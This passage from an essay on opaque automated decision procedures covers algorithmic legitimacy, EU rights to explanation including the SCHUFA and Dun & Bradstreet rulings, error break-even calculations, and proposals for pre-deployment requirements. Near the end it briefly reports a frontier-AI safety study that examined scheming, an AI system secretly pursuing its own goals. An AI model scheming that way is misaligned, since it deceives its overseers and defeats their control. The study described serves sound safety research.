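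These duties give the bank a reason to understand its own program, because it can hardly promise not to use an applicant's neighbourhood against her if it can't tell whether the program uses it. But understanding the program isn't enough to fulfil them, since the bank could know every weight in its model and still have nobody with the authority to read the applicant's letter.

### Government by algorithm

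When a government makes the decision, citizens who are not applicants may also have a claim. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses *algocracy* for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. He asks whether such a system can be legitimate, meaning that it has the right to exercise authority over people.

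Danaher thinks a government's legitimacy depends partly on the results of its decisions and partly on how it makes them. He models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund holds that even if experts would decide better, a government must be able to justify its procedures by reasons that the people it governs can understand. Danaher argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy.

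Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse. People used to store similar goods together, so anyone could learn where things were. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, so a book may sit beside a kitchen appliance. This reduces waste and speeds up orders. The workers know the system's general purpose, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similarly hard to understand, with each program bringing a real improvement and nobody noticing how much understanding has been lost.

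He also considers how much citizens have to understand. If a tax agency uses a program to choose whom to audit, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail. Knowing that the program picks likely evaders isn't enough. Nor is it enough that specialists can interpret the program, because citizens would then be deferring to the specialists, which is the kind of rule Estlund objected to. This requirement is much stronger than the one in the argument from intractable checking.

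Danaher thinks people have to weigh the gains from governments' use of algorithms against the loss of participation and understanding. Algorithms could catch more tax evasion, and a carefully built program might be less biased than the officials it replaces. He does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms.

In a reply, *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) proposes a weaker condition, under which incomprehensibility is only a prima facie reason to think a decision less legitimate. On this view, legitimacy comes in degrees, and a government must justify using an opaque program but may be able to do so.

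Chomanski first gives an argument that demands more of governments. He imagines a city that must consult the public before it changes a law, and holds the meeting in a place people can reach only by helicopter. Everyone is free to attend, but the poor can't afford to. A government that publishes its code does something similar, because learning to read code takes time and money. The people most often subject to decisions by such programs may be the least able to afford it. On this view, comprehensibility in principle has little value.

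Chomanski then compares algorithms with the officials people actually have. He imagines a biased queen who sits as judge and gets harsher when she is hungry. A sage who never explains herself starts to advise her, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate, and more accurate still when she defers to the sage completely. Chomanski thinks people should welcome both changes. He adds that real judges are less open than they seem. In one study of bail, judges said they had considered defendants' ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

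He has a good point that it would be unfair to demand more candour from a program than courts usually get from judges. But the auditors in his story have a record of who was really guilty, which real courts lack. A defendant can also challenge a judge's stated reasons on appeal, even if they were not the judge's real motives, and a higher court can overturn the sentence if those reasons don't support it.

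Chomanski also argues that voters lose little, because most of them know hardly anything about how governments decide. Most voters probably do know that little, but it matters less than he suggests. Most patients never studied Britain's formula for allocating livers, but a patient group did and warned everyone else. Citizens can rely on charities, journalists and opposition parties in this way as long as some of them can understand the procedure.

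Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to some further wrong, such as a violation of the public's rights. He adds that algorithms don't seem to be bound by the relevant obligations as human rulers are, so critics of algocracy need a new argument. The argument seems more persuasive about a machine that governs alone than about a tax agency, whose officials chose the program and still have obligations to the public.

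### Reasons for the whole system

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk worries that explaining individual decisions can increase a government's power over people. She discusses programs that estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home, and imagines one that tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, which might mean giving up alcohol or moving house. The explanation would help the parents get what they want by making them depend on the program. They would have little choice but to obey, and no way to ask whether the advice made sense.

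She thinks publishing the technical details wouldn't solve this, because it would mainly give power to the experts who can read them. She argues that governments owe citizens a *system-level justification*, an explanation in ordinary language of how a system distributes benefits and burdens, why that distribution is acceptable by standards people have settled politically, and who is responsible.

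One of her cases is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly revoked. The students received neither evidence nor grounds. If the department had told each student which phrases to avoid, they could have protected themselves by keeping quiet, but this would not have helped the public judge the policy.

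A government could give much of the justification Pamuk calls for without understanding every step of its program. The developers of the liver score, for example, could have tried to defend counting only five years of survival without discussing the score's weights. Her argument therefore supports openness about goals and effects more than a comprehensible mechanism. It still requires someone to know whom the program harms, and finding this out for a complex program takes a lot of testing.

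### What European law gives individuals

The European Union has turned some of these claims into legal rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person get a human involved, give their point of view and contest the decision.

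Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. An organisation that makes automated decisions of this kind must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". It normally has a month to reply. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble.

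Two newer laws go further in some respects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers lenders' assessments of whether a consumer can repay.

| Provision | Who has to answer | Which decisions | What the person can obtain on request |
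|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | the organisation that controls the data | solely automated, with serious effects | an explanation of how it used the person's data to reach the result |
| GDPR, Article 22 | the organisation that controls the data | the same, where the basis is a contract or consent | human involvement, a hearing for their view and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | the organisation using the system | based on a listed high-risk system, with serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights | a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
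| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | the lender | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | a clear explanation, a chance to give their view and a review by a person |

All four rights help people after an organisation has used the procedure on them, though the GDPR also requires organisations to give some general information when they collect the data. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by having an employee approve each result. The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive close much of that gap, because both also cover decisions in which people take part.

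The credit rules apply from 20 November 2026, through the national laws implementing the directive. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It was due to apply from August 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that governments approved amendments to the AI Act that June. According to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the amendments postpone the rules for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so a lender might argue that it need not answer requests under Article 86 until then. The GDPR may change too. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules.

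### SCHUFA and the ten-euro phone contract

In many credit decisions, one company calculates a score and another uses it. This was the problem in the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its methods only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said the lender had made the decision.

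The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. An agency can no longer avoid Article 22 simply by leaving the final refusal to its customers.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. But the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

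An expert appointed by a court in Vienna listed what the company should disclose. The list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice, however, held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty with "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or with a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court added that the complexity of the calculation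 does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The Court suggested that for a credit profile it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. It also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception.

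Under this judgment, publishing a program is neither necessary nor sufficient. CK is entitled to a true explanation, but the Court did not say that she must receive everything on the expert's list. She may therefore have to trust an authority or a judge to check that the explanation is true. The cryptographic proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed could help, because a company could use them to show that it had applied a particular rule without revealing the rule.

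### Whether the available methods are good enough

A bank that uses the three-row points table from earlier could easily meet this standard. It could tell an applicant that she scored 5 points and needed 6, and print the table underneath so that she could see both the principle and her own result.

A bank that uses a neural network has to explain its decisions afterwards, and each method for doing so fits the standard imperfectly. A counterfactual explanation comes closest to what the Court suggested, but it reveals nothing about the principles behind the decision. Shapley values don't show how different data would have changed the result. LIME's formula only imitates the network, so calling it the procedure "actually applied" would be hard to justify. A national court might accept a combination of these, especially if the bank had tested how closely they matched the network.

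*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic, describing rights of this kind as a "reassuring but ultimately misleading response" to a deep mismatch between legal reasoning and machine reasoning. The mismatch arises partly because legal explanations presuppose causes, while a model trained on old loans has learned only which facts tend to occur together.

That seems right about one question and wrong about another. The bank can find out what caused its program to refuse an applicant by changing the facts entered about her and running the program again, but it may have no idea why people with facts like hers repay less often. A person who wants to contest the reasons for a rule, as Vredenburgh hopes people will, needs to know why they do, and no method for explaining the network can supply that answer.

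### A right that few people can use

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a more practical objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), before the GDPR took effect. They thought the right to an explanation was too narrow and uncertain in law, and that the explanations computer scientists could offer did not match the "meaningful information" the GDPR called for. But their main worry was that most people lack the time, money and expertise to demand an explanation, understand it and act on it. They called the belief that transparency will protect people anyway the "transparency fallacy", and compared it to the consent people give online without reading what they agree to.

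The Court of Justice has since removed much of the legal uncertainty, in a case that is also good evidence for the rest of their objection. CK complained to the data protection authority, which took her side. The company went to court and lost in October 2019. She then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, and it refused, although the company had told her nothing new. When the Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, her case still had to go back to Vienna. Few people would have kept going over a contract worth €120 a year.

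Vredenburgh's free experts would help with the cost, and a consumer group could bring one case on behalf of thousands of people. Neither would address Edwards and Veale's further point that algorithms often harm groups, while the law gives the right to an explanation to individuals. A newcomer who learns why the bank refused her cannot tell from her own explanation that it refuses most newcomers. Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in the GDPR's other tools, including the assessments that organisations must make before using a risky system.

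## Whether to require comprehensibility before deployment

The European rights to an explanation help people after a bank has used its program on them. Step 4 of the argument would take effect earlier, by stopping the bank from using the program at all until someone comprehended it. Even if it is intractable to check an opaque program for certain faults, a ban doesn't follow automatically. People rely on many things they can't fully check, including one another. To get from "nobody can adequately check this" to "nobody should use it", one has to add three premises:

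1. Some alternative is available that would be no worse for the people affected.
2. An undetected fault could do serious harm, or harm that is hard to reverse.
3. No other evidence, such as test results or a long record, would give enough assurance.

A bank that gives up its program for deciding who gets a loan must use a points table or loan officers instead, or stop lending. Each of these will also deny some people loans they would have repaid. If the loan officers make more mistakes than the program, banning the program would not help applicants.

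The harm an automated decision procedure can cause varies a great deal. Nobody understood the combination of models that won Netflix's contest, but a bad film recommendation only wastes someone's evening. A borrower who is wrongly refused a loan can often try another bank, although that won't help if every bank buys its scores from the same agency. An error in allocating livers can't be corrected for a patient who has died waiting for one.

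Other evidence is sometimes enough to justify deploying a program that no one understands. Robbins would allow an opaque program to check emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Doctors soon learn whether each patient's heart had stopped, so the program's accuracy can be measured. Defenders of opaque diagnostic software similarly argue that controlled trials can provide enough evidence. A judge's sentences can't be checked for accuracy in this way, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with.

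COMPAS nearly satisfies all three premises. A formula using two facts predicted reoffending nearly as well, a wrong score can help keep someone in jail, and courts never find out what the people they kept in jail would have done if released. This is a strong case for requiring courts to use a procedure people can read. It does not apply to the emergency-call program, which detects more cardiac arrests than human operators do.

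### A break-even calculation

Suppose a bank decides 10,000 applications a year and will use whichever program it chooses for three years. A readable program makes 1,200 errors a year and an opaque one makes 900. Either may hide a fault, with the same probability *p*, that adds 2,000 errors a year until someone finds and repairs it. In the readable program, the bank's staff find the fault after six months. In the opaque one, nobody finds it within the three years. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected numbers of errors over three years are:

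- readable program: 3 × 1,200 + 1,000*p* = 3,600 + 1,000*p*
- opaque program: 3 × 900 + 6,000*p* = 2,700 + 6,000*p*

The readable program should make fewer errors when 3,600 + 1,000*p* is less than 2,700 + 6,000*p*, where *p* is the chance of a fault. That simplifies to 900 < 5,000*p*, so *p* has to exceed 0.18. If the chance of a fault is one in four, the bank should expect 3,850 errors from the readable program and 4,200 from the opaque one. If it is one in ten, the bank should expect 3,700 from the readable program and 3,300 from the opaque one.

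If testing finds the fault in the opaque program after one year, the fault adds 2,000 errors instead of 6,000. The readable program then does better only if 900 < 1,000*p*, that is, if *p* exceeds 0.9.

| How long the fault lasts in the opaque program | Errors it adds | The readable program is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2,000 | 0.90 |
| 18 months | 3,000 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 0.30 |
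| all 3 years | 6,000 | 0.18 |

If testing finds the fault within eleven months, the opaque program is better even if it is certain to have the fault. A bank that wants to use an opaque program therefore has to show that its tests would catch a serious fault quickly.

Whether a fault this large would go unnoticed for three years depends on the kind of errors it caused. It would raise the opaque program's error rate from 9% to 29%. If the extra errors were loans to people who defaulted, the bank would probably notice the fault from its losses within a year or so. If they were wrongful refusals, the decision record wouldn't show them as errors, although a drop in approvals might make someone suspicious. So the bottom row of the table is more realistic for wrongful refusals and the top row for bad loans.

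The result also depends on how much accuracy the bank gives up. Caruana and colleagues found that readable models did about as well as opaque ones on hospital records. If the readable program made 950 errors a year instead of 1,200, it would be better whenever *p* exceeded 0.03, or 0.15 if testing found the opaque program's fault after a year.

Finding a fault helps only once someone repairs it, as with the five-year limit in the liver score. If the bank's managers ignored the fault in the readable program for all three years, that program would lose its advantage, and the opaque one would be better whatever the value of *p*.

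Nobody knows *p*. The bank could count how many of its earlier programs had serious faults, but it would miss any faults that nobody found. That count is probably too low, particularly for opaque programs.

Adding up errors also leaves out who suffers from them. Suppose newcomers make up 2% of applicants, and the fault wrongly refuses half of them, or 100 people a year. Over three years, the fault adds 300 errors to the opaque program and 50 to the readable one, a difference of 250. The readable program makes 900 more ordinary errors, so the opaque one has the lower total even if the fault is certain to be present. To prefer the readable program, the bank would have to treat wrongly refusing a newcomer as at least 3.6 times as bad as an ordinary error. Many people would, because ordinary errors are scattered among applicants, while this fault denies credit to half of one group every year.

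Among ordinary errors, a bad loan mostly costs the bank money, while a wrongful refusal mostly costs the applicant. If nearly all of the 900 errors the opaque program avoids are bad loans, the bank gets the benefit of the extra accuracy while applicants bear the risk of the hidden fault. The error count also doesn't measure whether either program decides on acceptable grounds.

The bank may have no readable program to use instead. If its loan officers make 1,500 errors a year and have no hidden faults, they will make 4,500 over three years. The opaque program should make fewer errors than that on average, unless it has more than a 30% chance of a fault that nobody finds. In reality the officers will have hidden faults too, which raises that threshold.

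### Are people any more transparent?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People who judge whether someone will reoffend or repay a loan rely heavily on hunches and first impressions, some of them unconscious. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for an unshaven one. Kroll thought a bank should reject a model that judged people by their clothes, but the bank may well employ loan officers who do the same. People are also often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

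Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation but oppose the demand to see a program's inner workings. When people explain an important choice, even one that took months, they usually name the factor that mattered most and briefly defend it. Such explanations describe what the person believed and wanted, and nobody expects an account of the person's brain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of understanding behaviour the *intentional stance*. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should take a similar form, because unnecessary technical detail tends to make a decision harder to understand.

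Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), in *What's in the Box?*, reach much the same conclusion from administrative law. European authorities generally have to give reasons for their decisions, which means stating the legal basis, the relevant facts and the main considerations that connect the two. Their example is a Danish law that compensates parents for earnings they lose while caring for a seriously ill child at home. An authority that refuses a parent must say why the illness doesn't count as serious under the law. It doesn't have to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, and Olsen and colleagues think an account of a program's calculations would be just as irrelevant. They favour making algorithms more transparent, but reject the idea that authorities must do so before using AI.

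In the system they imagine, AI drafts decisions for caseworkers to finish. They propose an *administrative Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. An authority could use the program only if a caseworker couldn't immediately tell its decisions from a person's.

A program could pass this test for the wrong reasons. Olsen and colleagues point out that a learning program may pick up on a citizen's gender or income, or even the punctuation in the case notes, none of which is a valid legal ground. It could decide partly on punctuation and still produce a draft that discussed only the child's illness, and no caseworker would notice anything strange. Olsen and colleagues also address the worry that caseworkers will simply approve whatever the program drafts. They say this is a problem only if the drafts are legally worse than what people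 would have written, but the authority can't determine that from how human the drafts seem.

Caseworkers can also hide their real reasons, so this objection doesn't by itself justify holding programs to a stricter standard. But the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that in some situations algorithms should have to be more transparent than people, and there are some good reasons to agree with them.

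A program that has a fault repeats it in every case the fault affects. Suppose a bank has 100 loan officers who each decide 100 applications a year, and five of them are prejudiced against newcomers. Those five decide 500 applications a year, and a manager who compares the officers' refusals may notice them. Now suppose one program decides all 10,000 applications and has a one-in-twenty chance of the same prejudice. The expected number of applications decided with prejudice is still 500 a year, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. If the program is prejudiced, the manager has no other decisions to compare with its own, and a newcomer who applies again will get the same answer.

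People also have some idea of how other people go wrong. Banks forbid officers from approving loans to their own relatives because the temptation is obvious. An automated procedure might go wrong in ways nobody would think to forbid, such as judging a sick child's parents by a caseworker's use of commas.

Programs are much easier to test than people. A bank can run its program on one application ten thousand times, changing a single fact each time, and then repair it once for every future applicant. Loan officers would soon notice they were being tested, and the bank would have to retrain each of them separately. It therefore seems fair to demand more thorough testing of programs, but that is different from demanding that somebody comprehend them.

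Zerilli et al. and Olsen et al. are mainly concerned with what a bank or an authority should tell the people affected. A refused applicant may want only a few sentences of reasons, but the bank's auditors have to know whether those sentences are true. Step 4 is mostly about people in the auditors' position.

### A ban on opaque procedures

The simplest requirement is a ban on deploying procedures that people don't understand, and its reach depends on how much understanding it demands. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that nobody will ever completely explain a neural network. An explanation has to leave something out to be useful, just as a map has to be smaller than the country it shows. Demichelis also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people learn what words mean by using them and can't state full rules for their use. A network learns from examples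 which pictures to call cats, so on this view there may be no rule behind the label to discover. If Demichelis is right, a ban on everything that people can't completely explain would cover every neural network.

This argument is strongest for pictures and language. It is much weaker for loans, where a table of points may do nearly as well as a neural network. Demichelis also has in mind explaining a procedure without any ambiguity, which is more demanding than comprehending it. Despite his argument, he says it would be unacceptable in a liberal society not to try to interpret systems that are known to discriminate against vulnerable groups, and that highly theoretical discussions too often serve as cover for laziness or bad faith.

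France has adopted something like a ban for decisions by public authorities. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that let authorities make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They objected that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so that the authority wouldn't know which rules it had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018) upheld the law, but only because an authority has to meet certain conditions:

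- It must state in the decision that it used an algorithm, and describe the algorithm's main characteristics to the person on request. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing certain legally protected secrets, it may not decide by that algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which then has to decide without relying solely on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.

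The Conseil constitutionnel added that the authority must have enough control over the algorithm, and over any changes to it, to explain to the person intelligibly and in detail how it was applied to them. Authorities therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and validation.

This comes close to step 4 but still leaves much room for opaque programs. It applies to public authorities, and only when the algorithm decides alone. The prohibition is aimed at changes that nobody supervises. A neural network that stops learning before the authority starts using it doesn't revise its own rules, so the prohibition wouldn't cover it, even if it were far too complex to understand. The authority would still owe people a detailed explanation. An authority that retrained its network every month might validate each new version by testing it,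 without anyone comprehending it.

### A duty that depends on the stakes

Lawmakers can also make the requirement stricter as the possible harm increases. The EU's AI Act does this by reserving its main duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers (organisations that use the system, such as banks) to understand its results and use them properly. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups and what it can do to help explain its output.

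The European Commission's *Article 14* says that the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. They should also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. These requirements apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

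The Act's preamble goes further than its binding articles. *Recital 72*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that the design should enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works", and that transparency should be required before a system goes on the market. Article 13 imposes a duty before deployment, but unless regulators read "sufficiently" very strictly, it doesn't require anyone to comprehend the procedure. For example, if the instructions for a neural network said that 8% of past borrowers with a score of 83 defaulted, and that the scores are less reliable for newcomers, the bank's staff could interpret a score and use it sensibly without knowing how the network produced it.

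Neither article binds lenders yet, because both have been postponed to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same two dates for the transparency rule.

Lawmakers postponed these rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Developers still have no official standard for how transparent a lending program has to be.

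### A duty to justify opacity

Under Rudin's proposal, the bank could not use its neural network until it had proved that no readable model was about as accurate. This fits the break-even calculation, in which the readable program is the better choice if the gap in accuracy is small. The bank would have to build a readable model for the comparison, and might find that it was good enough to use.

It is difficult to prove that no good readable model exists. The bank could test all 60 million points tables for its ten approved facts, but it couldn't test every readable model of every kind. A bank that prefers its network also has little reason to look hard for one. A regulator could instead give outsiders the same records and let them try to match the network with a readable model.

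American bank regulators have chosen not to impose duties of this kind. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the danger of relying on wrong or misused models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, summarises the new guidance, which discusses how banks can test a model, check that it is conceptually sound, compare its predictions with what happened and deal with models they buy from others. Checking conceptual soundness requires knowing why a model ought to work, but not how it reaches each decision.

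The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They describe their approach as risk-based and expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, because both are new and changing quickly. A bank can still use the guidance as a checklist for an ordinary neural network that assesses loans. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

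### Staged use with monitoring

A bank can also introduce an opaque program gradually and watch the results. In the example, it could give the opaque program 1,000 randomly chosen applications in the first year and leave the other 9,000 to the readable one. Assume that a year's testing would find the opaque program's fault whether it decided 1,000 applications or 10,000.

The trial would cause 270 more ordinary errors than giving every decision to the opaque program, because the readable program makes three more mistakes per hundred decisions. Under the trial, a fault in the opaque program would add 200 errors during the year instead of 2,000. A fault in the readable program, which the staff would find after six months, would add 900. If each program has the same probability *p* of a fault, the trial avoids an expected 2,000*p* − 1,100*p* = 900*p* errors from faults. The trial is worthwhile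 when 900*p* is more than 270, which means *p* is above 0.30.

A thousand cases are more than enough to show that the error rate is 29% instead of 9%, as long as the bank also lends to some of the people the program would refuse. But only about 20 of those cases would be newcomers, so a fault that affected only newcomers could easily go unnoticed. And when the harm is irreversible, a trial limits how many people suffer it but doesn't help those who do. A hospital that tested an opaque liver score on a tenth of its patients would still have to justify using it on those patients.

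### Making the decision-maker show understanding

These requirements all apply to the procedure, while a proposal from August 2026 applies to the person who decides whether to use it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Developers of these systems increasingly write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the past, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system. Now developers write them under time pressure and with the help of AI, so a company may have a convincing safety case that nobody there really understands.

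Their remedy has two parts. An *Understanding Basis* sets out why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. It has to show that the safety argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and either agrees with outside sources or explains why it doesn't. It also has to identify the argument's simplifications and show that they are true enough for the purpose. For instance, a bank might assume that borrowers' incomes stay constant, which is false but may do little harm for a six-month loan.

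In a *Personal Understanding Statement*, the decision-maker then claims to understand enough to make the decision. This includes understanding the safety argument, the system in its setting, the purpose of the decision, and why this is the right decision to consider. For each, the decision-maker should be able to follow, explain, challenge and revise the reasoning, and predict how it would change if the circumstances did. Suggested tests include defending the safety case without help from AI and responding to an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw.

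The decision-maker doesn't have to understand everything personally. Barrett and colleagues allow *warranted deference*, which means relying on someone else's understanding and stating good grounds for doing so. The decision-maker must also keep a register of what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The bank's head of lending might write:

| Item | Does she understand it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What she does |
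|---|---|---|---|
| How the network combines twenty facts into a score | no | no, because tests on past borrowers establish its average accuracy | notes the gap and carries on |
| Whether the network treats neighbourhood as a reason to refuse people | no | yes | tests for it, or doesn't use the network |
| How the supplier corrected errors in the training data | only in outline | yes | relies on an independent audit of the supplier |

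This requirement is more precise than step 4. It names the person who has to understand, and it lets the head of lending use a network she can't follow as long as nothing important depends on the parts she doesn't understand. It would also make the question about neighbourhoods harder to overlook, because she would have to write down that she doesn't know the answer.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Barrett and colleagues examined the risk of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They also applied the method to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where the uncertainty and the stakes are far higher. They report that the method was workable in both cases, and that looking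 for gaps in understanding led to changes in the system, the safety argument and the decision.

However, the team never gave anyone the tests it devised for decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a system from one who has prepared good answers. The people who tried out the method had also helped develop it, and the company was fictional.

Deference could be a weak point. The head of lending may defer to her engineers, who defer to the supplier, whose staff defer to test results. Each could have good reasons to defer even if nobody in the chain knew whether the network penalised newcomers. Barrett and colleagues require evidence for every such step, but they found in their trial that developers of frontier AI don't currently give customers the safety cases that would provide it. They also expect the understanding needed for the most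 critical decisions to be spread across many people and documents, which would make it much harder to say whose statement should count.
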